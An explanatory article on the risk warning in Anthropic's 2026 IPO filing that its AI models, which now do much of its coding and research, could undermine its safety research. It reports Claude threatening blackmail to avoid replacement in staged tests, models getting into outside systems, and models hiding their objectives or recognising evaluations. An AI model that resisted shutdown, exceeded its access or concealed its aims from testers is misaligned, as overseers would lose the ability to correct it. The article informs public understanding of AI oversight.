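# Anthropic's warning to investors that its AI models could undermine its own safety research

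## Anthropic, its share offering and the ideas behind the warning

In October 2026, the AI company Anthropic told investors that its AI models now write much of its code and do a growing share of its research, including the research meant to keep those models safe. It warned that if the models behave in ways the company did not intend, they could undermine that research, weaken people's control over them and gain access to outside computer systems without permission.

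Anthropic gave the warning in the document it had to file with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) before it could sell shares to the public. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) listed five risks that stood out in that document and put this one under the heading of the company's own models going rogue.

Anthropic is based in San Francisco and makes Claude, a family of AI models that people use for writing, programming and research. Its seven co-founders include Dario Amodei, the chief executive, and Daniela Amodei, the president. In a letter to prospective shareholders, the founders wrote that they had started the company largely "to help the world realize AI's benefits and avoid its dangers". In *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*, Ortutay (2026) reported for the Associated Press that Anthropic also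 courts business customers by stressing how seriously it takes safety.

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a public purpose written into its charter. According to the cover of its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the company must balance the financial interests of its stockholders, the best interests of the people its conduct materially affects, and its stated purpose, which is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity. The cover does not rank these, so the legal form does not compel Anthropic to put safety first when safety costs money. It does mean that damage to the company's safety research would be a failure to fulfill its chartered purpose as well as a business problem.

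Selling shares to the public may make it harder for Anthropic to balance safety against building better models. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, noted that Anthropic ties its success to having the best models, while admitting that their abilities may grow faster than its safety measures. New shareholders could add to the pressure for better models, but they will have little say because the co-founders hold 50.1% of the votes on most questions and a trust whose members have no financial stake elects most of the board.

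### The filing and its risk factors

An S-1 is the registration statement that a company files with the SEC before its initial public offering (IPO), its first sale of shares to the public. Most of it is a prospectus, which investors are supposed to read before they buy. The prospectus covers the company's accounts, executive pay and dividend policy, as well as who controls the company and what could go wrong. The company may not sell any shares until the registration statement takes effect.

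The warning about safety research is Anthropic's own account, written with its lawyers. The SEC does not vouch for what a company writes in its S-1, and Anthropic's cover page carries the usual notice that no regulator has approved the shares or judged whether the prospectus is accurate or adequate.

The risk factors describe what might harm the company or the value of its shares. A restaurant chain might list the price of beef, an outbreak of food poisoning and the end of a lease. Brian Mulberry, a market strategist at Zacks Investment Research, told Ortutay that the purpose of risk factors is to let people know what they are getting into before they invest. A risk factor usually describes something that could happen without estimating how likely it is.

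Many of Anthropic's risk factors could appear in any technology company's filing. Key staff might leave. A few large customers account for much of the revenue and could cut back. The company might run short of computing power or commit to more than it needs. Anthropic also describes a court fight with the Pentagon, the use of its models by criminals and hostile states, and the possibility that advanced AI poses "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

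The offering took a little under six months from first draft to first trade. On June 1, 2026, Anthropic announced that it had confidentially submitted a draft S-1, which gave it the option of going public once the SEC finished its review. It had not yet set a price or a number of shares. MLex noted in *Anthropic submits confidential S-1 to SEC in advance of IPO* (2026) that the draft's account of the investment risks was also confidential. The public first saw an S-1 on October 26.

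A week later, on November 2, Anthropic filed an amendment. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) describes the changes, which were mostly financial and chiefly concerned the third-quarter results. But Anthropic also added to the risk factors, telling investors that it might "imminently" meet a definition in its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), which links its models' abilities to the safeguards and reports they require. The definition concerns AI dramatically speeding up the company's progress. Anthropic based this warning on internal estimates and its expectations for future models, so it was partly a forecast.

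The shares began trading on the Nasdaq on November 19 under the symbol ANT. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion, a record, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). The previous record was the $75 billion SpaceX raised in June. Anthropic's shares closed on the first day at just over $97, which Stan (2026), in *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*, gives as 17% above the offer price. The warning had been available to buyers for 24 days by then. Their enthusiasm shows that it did not put them off, but it is unclear from the share price whether they weighed this risk and accepted it or never read about it.

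Nolan counted about 94 pages of risk factors in Anthropic's filing of roughly 300 pages. Ortutay counted 93 of 335, and Mills put the share at about a third. SpaceX, which competes with Anthropic in AI, devoted 38 of more than 250 pages to its own risk factors, or about 15%. Anthropic's share was roughly twice that on any of these counts.

The page count, however, is a poor measure of how much Anthropic disclosed about the dangers of its models, because most of those pages concern other things. Mowshowitz (2026), who regularly analyzes AI companies' documents, called S-1s mostly repetitious boilerplate in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the filing. Mowshowitz also thought that Anthropic had played the danger down "quite a lot", mentioning existential risk only briefly. Mills read the same pages and called them unusually candid, but Mills was comparing Anthropic with other companies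 going public, while Mowshowitz was comparing the filing with the danger itself.

### What the terms mean

An AI model is a program that a developer trains instead of writing its rules by hand. During training, a computer adjusts a huge number of numerical settings until the program gets good at producing useful text. The Claude models are large language models, which learn mainly from vast quantities of writing. They can, for example, turn a rambling complaint to a landlord into a polite letter. Because nobody wrote a model's rules, developers cannot read them to find out how it will behave and have to rely heavily on tests.

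An AI agent is a model that can use tools and work through a task in steps, looking at the result of each step before taking the next. Asked to arrange a trip, an agent might look up trains, compare fares, fill in the booking form and add the journey to the calendar. Agents can also do large jobs. One early tester used a recent Claude model to move 680,000 lines of code from one system to another in under a day, which Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) compares with weeks of work for an engineering team. Agents are harder to supervise because they may act before anyone checks their work. A person can read a letter that a model has drafted before sending it, but an agent booking a trip may already have paid for the ticket.

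Misalignment is a model's tendency to act on aims or habits that its developer did not intend. Suppose a shop tells an agent to reduce the number of unanswered complaints to zero, and the agent marks every complaint as answered without replying to any customer. Training that rewarded a low count could produce this habit even though nobody wanted it.

Honest mistakes and misuse are easy to confuse with misalignment. A model that misreads the date of a meeting has made an honest mistake, and a fraudster who gets a model to write a scam email is misusing it. In a risk document from April 2026, Anthropic excluded both from its definition of the threat from misaligned models, but included harmful actions whose added risk is only a side effect of what the model was doing. A model such as the agent in the shop can therefore be misaligned without having a secret plan or wishes of any kind.

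Oversight means the reviews, monitoring and limits that people use to check and correct what a model does. A bank applies the same idea when it requires a second signature on large payments. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), one of a series in which the company makes its case about how likely its models are to cause catastrophic harm, describes several forms of oversight at Anthropic. Automated monitoring searches the records of what models have done. Reviewers check proposed changes to code. Sandboxes, sealed-off computing environments, are supposed to keep a model from reaching anything outside them.

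These measures have limits. Mills reports that Anthropic told investors its models could do so much work on their own that human reviewers would be unable to keep up. A sandbox can also fail to isolate a model. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that Claude models got into real outside systems on four occasions during cybersecurity tests because someone had mistakenly left the test environment connected to the internet.

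Safety research is work to find, measure and correct dangerous behaviour in AI models. For example, researchers might give a model a hard task with an easy way to cheat and count how often it cheats. Then they change the training and count again.

If a model writes or runs a test for bad habits, or summarises the results, its own bad habits can distort the measurement. Anthropic had considered this case before it filed to sell shares. Its definition of the threat, which *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* quotes, describes a model that tampers with an organisation's systems or decisions in a way that makes serious harm more likely later on. Anthropic's example was a model "altering the results of AI safety research".

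Internal use is a company's use of its own models for its own coding, research and testing. For example, an Anthropic engineer might ask Claude to fix a fault in the company's software. An insurance firm's use of Claude to fix its own software doesn't count. Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic says Claude now writes more than 80 percent of its merged code, which is code that has gone into the company's working software. Internal use can also start before a model is released to the public.

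### The models that recur

Claude models come in several lines, among them Opus, Fable and Mythos. Fable and Mythos models with the same number are a single underlying model under two sets of rules, as Gangwar (2026), in *Claude Fable 5.2 brings big gains in coding and robotics*, explains. Fable has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology and is open to all users. Mythos lacks those safeguards, and only authorised organisations can use it. Five models matter most for the warning:

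- Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on April 7, 2026, is a general-purpose model so good at finding software flaws that the company offered it only to selected organisations for defensive security work.
- Claude Mythos 5 is a later Mythos model and one of the two main subjects of the August 2026 Risk Report.
- Model 2 is the Risk Report's label for a successor to Mythos 5 that Anthropic had not released but was already using.
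- Claude Opus 5.5, released on September 22, 2026, was the newest Opus model when Anthropic filed its S-1.
- Claude Mythos 5.2 came out on November 9, 2026, two weeks after the public filing and ten days before the shares began trading.

Model 2, which customers could not buy, is the least familiar of these and the closest to the subject of the warning. SiliconANGLE reported that Anthropic's staff used it heavily to write software, produce training data for other models and automate engineering tasks. It was somewhat more capable than Mythos 5, by about 1.5 points on Anthropic's own index of ability, with wide margins of error. It had gone through a shorter set of tests than Anthropic runs before a release, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

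Anthropic knew all this when it assessed the risk. Its *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5, a report on the tests it had run before release, repeated the conclusion of its August Risk Report that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low. Anthropic filed the S-1 about five weeks later.

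## What the warning says, step by step

Anthropic did not set out its warning about safety research in one place. Parts of it appear in several of the risk factors, which start on page 26 of the S-1, and a related sentence is on page 186, in another part of the prospectus. Together they make an argument with six steps:

1. Anthropic's models "write a large and growing share of our code" and do more and more of its research, including safety research.
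2. Misaligned behaviour in this work could undermine it, put weaknesses into the company's systems or into the training of future models, or leave models outside the company's control.
3. Models have become better at concealing their objectives or behaviour, so Anthropic's ability to measure how aligned they are "may decline as a result".
4. Models working on their own could do more than human reviewers can keep up with.
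5. Flaws in today's models "could propagate into the next versions" and grow worse from one version to the next.
6. Anthropic may recognise that its progress has sped up only "after it has occurred".

Heavy use of models does harm only if the models behave in misaligned ways. Anthropic can catch such behaviour mainly by testing its models and having people check their work. If models conceal this behaviour, the tests become less reliable, and the amount of work makes checking harder. Either method could still reveal the problem, but if both fail, Anthropic may use flawed models to build new ones, perhaps while moving faster than it realises.

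Anthropic presents some of this as fact and some as possibility:

| Step | Fact or possibility? | What Anthropic tells investors |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Models do much of the work | Fact | They "write" code and "increasingly perform" research |
| Misaligned behaviour damages the work | Possibility | It "could undermine that work" |
| Alignment becomes harder to measure | Fact, then possibility | Models have become better at concealment; the ability to measure alignment "may decline" |
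| Reviewers fall behind | Fact, then possibility | Models are becoming harder to monitor; their work could outpace reviewers |
| Flaws pass into later models | Possibility | Flaws "could propagate" |
| Anthropic notices faster progress late | Possibility | It "may not identify" the change in time |

Anthropic therefore tells investors as fact that the conditions for trouble exist, and presents damage to its safety research as a possible result.

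### Models doing safety research

In the most important sentence, which Nolan quotes, Anthropic first states that its models do much of the coding and research, then lists what misaligned behaviour in internal use could do as a result.

A model could undermine the work, for instance by building a poor tool for catching bad behaviour. It could also introduce vulnerabilities, weak points that an attacker or another model might use later. Anthropic mentions vulnerabilities in its own systems and in the training of future models. Finally, models could end up "operating outside of our intended controls". For example, an agent with permission to use one folder might find a way into the rest of the network.

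The words "including our safety research" extend the warning beyond faulty software. If a model undermines that research, Anthropic may trust a model that it should have held back. A bad billing program written by a model may lose Anthropic money, but it doesn't stop the safety tests from working.

The warning about safety research covers only misaligned behaviour during Anthropic's internal use of its models, which makes it narrower than some of the company's other language. According to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Warns of "Catastrophic or Existential Risks To Humanity" Ahead of IPO* (2026), the company also described its AI's potential to "behave in unintended, misaligned, or autonomous ways". That wording is broader because unintended behaviour can include honest mistakes, and a model can act autonomously while doing what its user wants.

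In its August Risk Report, Anthropic argued that its own use of its models was more likely to lead to catastrophic harm than use outside the company. The argument covered both misalignment the company already knew about and misalignment that appears only in certain situations. A customer's agent might damage the customer's business, but a model used inside Anthropic can work on the next model and on the tests for it.

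With the phrase "increasingly perform," Anthropic tells investors that models are doing more of this work, but not how much they do. They plausibly do much of it. Claude already writes most of the company's merged code, although Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* cautions that lines of code measure quantity over quality. Models also take part in safety work. For example, the August Risk Report includes Claude's review of the company's assessment of the risk from its models.

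Claude had also misbehaved in minor ways in internal use by the time Anthropic filed. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (Anthropic, October 9, 2026) describes cases in which Claude had, for example, worked around restrictions on reaching data. Anthropic said the cases it had found so far had minimal real-world impact. They make it more plausible that a model could misbehave while doing research, but they are not examples of a model damaging safety research.

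### Tests and human reviewers

A test for misalignment is useful only if researchers can use a model's behaviour in the test to predict how it will behave elsewhere. A model that behaves well only when it expects a test can pass and still be misaligned, and the better it gets at recognising tests, the less researchers can learn from a pass. According to Nolan, Anthropic told investors that its models had become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives or behaviour. This is why Anthropic expects that its measurements may become less reliable.

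Anthropic described a related problem in an earlier version of the prospectus, which Reuters reviewed in September, four weeks before the public filing. The Straits Times' *Anthropic warns AI may pose 'existential risks to humanity' in IPO filing* (2026) carried the Reuters report. Anthropic wrote in the earlier version that models' potential awareness of its evaluations "creates a significant limitation on our ability to assess model safety". Researchers call it evaluation awareness when a model recognises or suspects that it is being tested.

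Evaluation awareness can spoil a test even if the model isn't concealing anything. Suppose researchers invent an emergency to see whether a model will break a rule. If the model realises the emergency is invented, its decision may be a poor guide to what it would do in a real one. Concealment is worse because the model's behaviour misleads the researchers about what it is trying to do. In both cases, a good result is weaker evidence that the model is safe.

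The two passages also differ in how certain Anthropic sounds. In the September version, Anthropic called the awareness only "potential" but described the limitation in the present tense, as something that already exists. In the October filing, it wrote that its ability to measure alignment "may decline". Both can be true, because Anthropic's tests can have a serious weakness today and still get worse.

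Tests can miss a model's abilities as well as its tendencies. The Straits Times reports that, in the September version, Anthropic also warned about abilities that models unexpectedly develop during training. The company might not discover them until after it had released a model and a significant safety incident had occurred. Investors would therefore have reason to doubt that passing tests before release shows a model is safe.

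If the tests fail, people might still catch a problem by checking what the models produce. Mills reports that the difficulty is mainly speed, since models may produce more work than people can check. That could happen even with a perfectly honest model, and people would then have to choose which work to check.

Anthropic has already had to check more text than any team could read. When it searched for more cases of models getting into outside systems, it had Claude review 9.2 million transcripts, or records of what models had done. This is a sensible use of a model, but it shows how the steps of the warning reinforce each other. When people cannot keep up with the models, the obvious solution is to have models do more of the checking, which gives models a larger part in the safety work.

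Anthropic also told investors that it has safeguards to detect and block misuse and misbehaviour. It conceded that these "are incomplete" and "have been and may in the future again be circumvented", according to ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026). Because the safeguards are also meant to stop people from misusing the models, this does not show that a model got around them on its own.

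On page 186, Anthropic wrote that misaligned AI systems could corrupt how institutions make decisions, or cause large-scale harm through actions that are "not visible or understandable to their users and operators". It was writing about AI in general, but when Anthropic uses its models internally, it is both the user and the operator.

### Later models and faster progress

*Anthropic's IPO statement* (Carpenter, 2026), a sardonic blog post about the filing, quotes a passage from page 28. In it, Anthropic warned that "any systemic flaw, bias, or error" in its current models could spread to the models and products it builds with them. The flaws could then compound "in ways that may be difficult to detect or remediate".

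Suppose a model writes practice questions for its successor and gives high marks to answers that sound confident, whether or not they are right. The successor learns to sound confident, and it may reward confidence even more when it writes questions for the next model. Anthropic's wording is broad enough to cover a case like this, where flaws could build up without any model being dramatically misaligned or trying to deceive anyone.

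Earlier in 2026, Anthropic had described the same process in stronger terms. According to Tom's Hardware, the company warned that misalignment that is rare and survivable today could compound with each generation of models, "growing more frequent but less understood until we lose control of them". Anthropic also described a better possible outcome, in which a sufficiently capable and well-aligned model chose to stop its own development.

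The ending is milder on page 28, where Anthropic tells investors that if it cannot manage these risks, its ability to deploy the most advanced and useful models "could be adversely affected". This is partly because a risk factor has to explain what would happen to the business. Still, the comparison supports Mowshowitz's complaint that Anthropic mostly treats alignment problems as prosaic. "Flaw, bias, or error" could describe a fault in almost any software. But elsewhere in the risk factors, Anthropic mentions models operating outside its controls, so it did not leave out loss of control altogether.

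Finally, Anthropic warned that it might not recognise a significant acceleration in its development until afterwards. If its models' abilities then outpaced its safety, alignment and security measures, it might be unable to "adequately assess or mitigate the resulting risks". Ortutay quotes a similar passage, in which Anthropic connects this danger with the models' part in its research and warns that AI could progress "beyond our ability to evaluate and safeguard new models".

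Noticing the acceleration late matters because safety measures take time to prepare. If researchers need three months to develop a good test for a new ability, they have to start three months before a model has it. A company that discovers the acceleration only once the model is finished will not have the test ready in time.

The warning Anthropic added in its November amendment shows that it partly anticipated an acceleration, so one is less likely to take the company completely by surprise. But Anthropic could still misjudge when the acceleration will happen or how large it will be.

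Mowshowitz reads the filing as a plan for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and build their own successors, and says Anthropic claims it will lose to its rivals without it. Carpenter also found that much of the filing presents such development as essential. Anthropic does not propose to avoid the risks it warns about by relying less on its models. If the plan succeeds, models will do even more of the work that the warning is about.

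### Blackmail, shutdown and outside systems

Mills reports that, according to Anthropic's filing, AI models, among them Anthropic's own, have already shown behaviour resembling blackmail, including attempts to resist being shut down.

In reporting on the September version, The Straits Times wrote that models "could" show "self-preserving behaviours", including attempts to "resist shutdown" and to "conceal or manipulate information", as well as behaviour "resembling blackmail". "Could" and "have exhibited" are the reporters' words, and Anthropic had disclosed the best-known example the year before, so the difference in wording doesn't show that Anthropic began presenting a possibility as a fact between September and October.

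That example came from a staged test described in TechSpot's *Anthropic warns IPO investors its AI could end humanity* (2026). Anthropic gave its model Claude Opus 4 access to a made-up company's emails, which suggested that another system would soon replace the model and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. Claude threatened to reveal the affair. In a later simulation, the model faced both a shutdown and a conflict over its goals, and it resorted to blackmail 96% of the time.

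Anthropic had designed these situations to make the model choose between harmful behaviour and accepting replacement or failure, so the 96% rate does not measure how often Claude would blackmail someone in ordinary use. Anthropic later said the behaviour came from internet text that portrays AI as evil and intent on preserving itself. After Anthropic changed its training, newer models, starting with Claude Haiku 4.5, no longer used blackmail in these tests.

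That improvement is good news, but it is hard to know how much weight to give it, because the training may have removed the tendency or the newer models may be better at recognising a staged situation. Anthropic's warning about evaluation awareness applies to results like this one.

The connection between blackmail and safety research is indirect, because no one in the staged tests asked Claude to do safety research. But a model that will threaten an engineer to avoid being replaced might also interfere with a test that could lead to its replacement. The blackmail results make it more reasonable to worry about such interference, but they don't show that it has happened.

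Anthropic also told investors about the four times its models got into outside systems. Mills reports that the company said it had found no sign of the models pursuing goals beyond their assigned tasks or trying to evade oversight. The cases show that models have acted outside the limits Anthropic meant to set, but they are not evidence of damage to safety research.

### What Anthropic left out

Anthropic gives no probability for any of the six steps. "Could" covers both an event that happens once in a thousand years and one that will probably happen next spring, so investors cannot tell from the wording how worried the company is about each step.

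Its August Risk Report is more helpful in this respect because it shows which dangers the company considers remote. Anthropic argued that its models were unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to act against their overseers without being noticed. It called severe misalignment that affects a model's behaviour everywhere without the company's knowledge "very unlikely". Anthropic did not put numbers on these judgements, and it listed reasons why it might be wrong, including that evaluation awareness might be more common than it believed.

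Anthropic's Dario Amodei has put the probability that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%, according to Nolan. The Straits Times reports that Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at the company, put the chance that AI could kill humans within the next decade at more than 10%. Neither figure measures the chance that a model will spoil Anthropic's safety research. A model could do that without killing anyone, and another company's AI could cause a catastrophe even if Anthropic's research were sound.

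Anthropic also does not claim in the warning that a model has sabotaged safety research. The phrase "could undermine that work" leaves open the possibility that this has already happened. But Anthropic used the past tense for safeguards that had failed and for models that had entered outside systems, so it would probably have done the same for any serious case of sabotage it knew about. The wording is only weak evidence that there has been no sabotage, since Anthropic could not report a case it had failed to notice.

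Investors also have little information about how much work is at risk. Anthropic did not disclose its spending on safety research in the September version, according to The Straits Times. The company had said separately that safety work used roughly 6% of its AI research computing in one sampled week in July. That gives some idea of the size of the effort, but not of how much of it the models did.

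## How much of Anthropic's work its models do

Anthropic bases its warning on a claim it presents as fact, that its models write much of its code and do a growing share of its research. That sentence of the S-1 contains no numbers, but Anthropic and an outside evaluator published some between June and November 2026. These numbers support the claim well for code and fairly well for research that makes models more capable. There is very little evidence about how much safety research the models do.

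### Code

Claude wrote a low single-digit percentage of Anthropic's merged code before February 2025, when the company launched its coding agent, Claude Code. By May 2026, Claude's share was more than 80%. Anthropic explains in a footnote to *When AI builds itself* that this is the share of lines in its working software that it can trace to Claude. The tracing misses some of Claude's lines, and automatic tools produced some of the others, so staff typed less than the remaining fifth. The company's leaders have publicly estimated 90% or more, but they also count scripts and experimental code.

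A count of lines shows who wrote the code but not who decided what it should do. If an engineer spends a morning working out how a program should behave and Claude then writes it in ten minutes, every line counts as Claude's. Anthropic says people still supply the goal but no longer need to supply the method.

The typical engineer at Anthropic merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic calls this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain, because more code isn't necessarily better code. METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, suggests a far smaller gain in a note titled "Because 8 ≈ e², Anthropic's researcher uplift is plausibly >2x".

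The amount of code matters more for the warning than for productivity. Somebody has to check eight times as much code, whether or not it is eight times as useful, and Anthropic says that human review has become a bottleneck. An automated Claude reviewer now reads every proposed change before it can merge. When Anthropic tested this reviewer on old code, it found that the reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. Using the reviewer is a real gain, since the company's engineers had missed those bugs, but it also means that Claude now checks a lot of code that Claude wrote.

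Claude has also become more reliable. On the most open-ended coding tasks, it succeeded in 76% of sessions in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. Another Claude model judged the sessions, counting one as a success if the agent clearly did what the user wanted without needing correction. This is a reasonable measure of usefulness but a poor test for sabotage, because a session could still count as a success if Claude left a weakness in a program and the engineer didn't notice.

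### What staff say about their own speed

In March 2026, Anthropic polled 130 employees from its research teams. The median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with Mythos Preview as they would have without AI. Anthropic thought the true figure was somewhat lower, partly because many respondents might not have thought hard about the question.

Other researchers were less willing to rely on the poll. Redwood Research, an AI safety group, asked in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* what the question had been and how long people had spent answering it. It suggested that Anthropic either explain what its leaders believed about the speed-up or stop publishing surveys that it did not itself find meaningful. METR (2026) had also objected to the sample size, framing and coarse questions of a staff survey in Anthropic's February Risk Report,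 and concluded that the results provided little evidence about the overall risk.

METR's earlier research on software developers found that people can overestimate how much AI helps them. But experiments can underestimate it. In a February update on its trial of developers' productivity, METR (2026) explained that the trial was missing many of the tasks on which developers expected AI to help most, as well as some of the keenest users. It therefore considered its estimate a likely lower bound. As the tools improve, it becomes harder to find people who will work without them for a comparison.

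By October, Anthropic's staff were reporting much larger gains. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes informal polls on the messaging service Slack in which employees voted with emoji. On average, they said that the company's most capable internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. This does not show that the gain has tripled since March, because the two polls used different methods. The answers also cover only each person's own work, and a researcher who sets up an experiment in an afternoon instead of two weeks may still have to wait for the computers to run it.

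### Research

Anthropic distinguishes between carrying out experiments and choosing which ones to do. Claude is already better than skilled people at some parts of carrying them out. Anthropic gives each model it releases some code that trains a small AI system and asks the model to make the code run as fast as possible without breaking it. Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times faster in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make it four times faster. Anthropic warns against reading these numbers as gains in real training, since the result depends heavily on how much room for improvement the original code leaves.

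Claude is weaker at judgement. Anthropic collected 129 moments at which one of its researchers had taken a wrong turn, showed Claude the work up to that point and asked what it would do next. Another Claude model, which could see how the session ended, judged the answers. It preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the researcher's choice 64% of the time, up from 51% for the best model of November 2025. But on 127 other moments, where the researcher had chosen well, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. Claude may be useful as a second opinion when a researcher has taken a wrong turn, but these results don't justify letting it direct the research.

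Anthropic's August Risk Report describes how staff used the company's newest models. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, they used Mythos 5 "heavily" and also used the unreleased Model 2, but "heavily" doesn't quantify the use. Model 2 was a "noticeable improvement" on many internal tasks, though the jump was smaller than the one from Opus 4.6 to Mythos earlier in the year.

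The same report also shows why the models' research ability is getting harder to assess. Anthropic was less confident in its assessment of Model 2 than in earlier assessments because models were already getting nearly full marks on its most concrete tests, so those tests could no longer measure improvement.

### The three September measurements

On September 17, 2026, Anthropic published three measurements of AI development and proposed that other companies adopt them. This came days after Dario Amodei called for the leading developers to slow down together. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes the three as measuring how much AI research AI performs, how well people oversee agents' actions, and how Anthropic divides its computing power.

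Anthropic tries to distinguish research that AI leads from research on which AI collaborates with people. AI leads when it makes the more consequential decisions, such as which direction the research should take (Wheatley, 2026, *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*). Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development, according to a summary on a Korean programmers' forum, *Anthropic, 내부의 AI 개발 속도를 측정하는 3가지 지표 공개 공개* (2026).

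This is much lower than the 80% for code, as one would expect, because leading a project takes more than writing its software. It is still high, given that in most cases where Anthropic's researchers had chosen a good next step, its models chose a worse one. Perhaps Claude mainly leads the more routine projects. The writer Benjamin Todd extrapolated from Anthropic's data that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes this forecast. It assumes that the remaining three quarters of the work will be about as easy for AI to take over as the first quarter was.

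The oversight measurement covers how well people can see what agents do on Anthropic's systems and step in. Both have become harder because an agent can now assign dozens of tasks to other agents, and the person who approved the original request may never see most of the resulting work. A falling oversight score would be a more direct sign of the trouble Anthropic warns about than a rising share of AI-led research, because heavy use of models is much less dangerous when people can still stop them.

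Computing power is the easiest of the three for an outsider to check. People can disagree about whether Claude led a project, but the hours that chips spent on it are recorded. Anthropic therefore considers computing "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research. The company can see where its effort goes, and how that changes, by tracking how it divides its computing power.

For now, all three measurements depend on Anthropic's own data. The company plans to place evaluators from several independent organisations inside its offices to monitor figures like these, and to give them access comparable to that of its internal risk teams.

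### METR's estimate of the speed-up

None of the figures so far shows how much faster Anthropic's models are improving. Tom's Hardware noted that the June publication did not separate AI's contribution from those of greater computing power, more data and human research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) attempts to answer both questions from outside the company.

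The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free access to its models, which METR used mostly to analyse data. METR saw the scores of unreleased models but did not ask to try them. Anthropic could turn down individual requests.

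The main public evidence comes from AECI, Anthropic's version of an index that the research group Epoch AI designed to combine many tests into a single score. METR compared how fast the scores rose after October 2025 with how fast they had risen before. It then made a broader judgement from everything it had seen, taking March 2024 to October 2025 as the earlier period:

| Basis of the estimate | Speed compared with the earlier period |
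| --- | --- |
| AECI, main analysis | 1.9 times, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 |
| AECI, other ways of analysing the tests | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| AECI, including models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised it |

Anthropic progressed at 1.9 times the old rate, making nearly two years of progress in one. The confidence interval understates the uncertainty in this result because it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. As Brinsa explains, the result also depends on METR's assumptions about the difficulty of the tasks, and most of the alternative assumptions fitted the data about equally well.

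The unreleased models strengthen the case. Mowshowitz points out that they raise the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9, and that including them makes it harder to argue that there was a single jump with Mythos and that progress otherwise continued as before than it would be from the released models alone. On the other hand, Anthropic had a relatively slow stretch before late 2025, which could make the later rise look steeper. The figure of 1.4 is another reason for doubt. To explain it, METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that other companies may tune their models more closely to the tests.

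METR was more tentative about the cause, though it confidently ruled out faster growth in the computing power used for training. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, while other factors probably played a large part in late 2025. Anthropic's staff disagreed about the cause. One researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up and now tried far more of them. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. Most of what METR described was AI helping people with their research, but staff also reported early signs of models working more independently on parts of training.

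Readers cannot check much of this. Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, with the aim of "removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder who oversees its scaling policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to verify. The redacted evidence includes METR's reasons for attributing most of the current acceleration to AI and its analysis of possible bottlenecks. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. The public can therefore examine the evidence for Anthropic's speedup more closely than the evidence that its models caused it, which is the part that matters for the warning.

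The estimate is more credible because it does not come from a hostile critic or from the company alone. McCandlish wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. Anthropic is probably not unusual in how much of its work its models do, since Mowshowitz considers the result consistent with both OpenAI's and Anthropic's statements.

### The threshold for dramatic acceleration

In its November amendment to its S-1, Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" a threshold defined in its Responsible Scaling Policy. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) sets out the two conditions in the version that took effect in July 2026. First, Anthropic must observe or expect progress in its models' abilities at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research. Second, it must be plausible that the faster progress is due to automation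 of the research, rather than more computing power or other inputs.

Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher who did not work on the assessment or see the redacted evidence, argues that Anthropic has already crossed the threshold. Cotra cites METR's findings that progress had roughly doubled and that AI was probably the main reason. The policy's wording supports this argument, since it requires only that Anthropic expect the doubling and that the link to AI be plausible.

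The argument has two weak points. First, METR compared recent progress with the average from March 2024 to October 2025, whereas the policy uses the fastest sustained rate. If some earlier stretch was faster than that average, progress has less than doubled by the policy's standard. Second, part of the acceleration did not come from AI. If progress doubled and AI supplied 80% of the increase, AI alone would have brought it to about 1.8 times the old rate, and someone who wanted AI to account for the full doubling could say that Anthropic had not yet met the standard.

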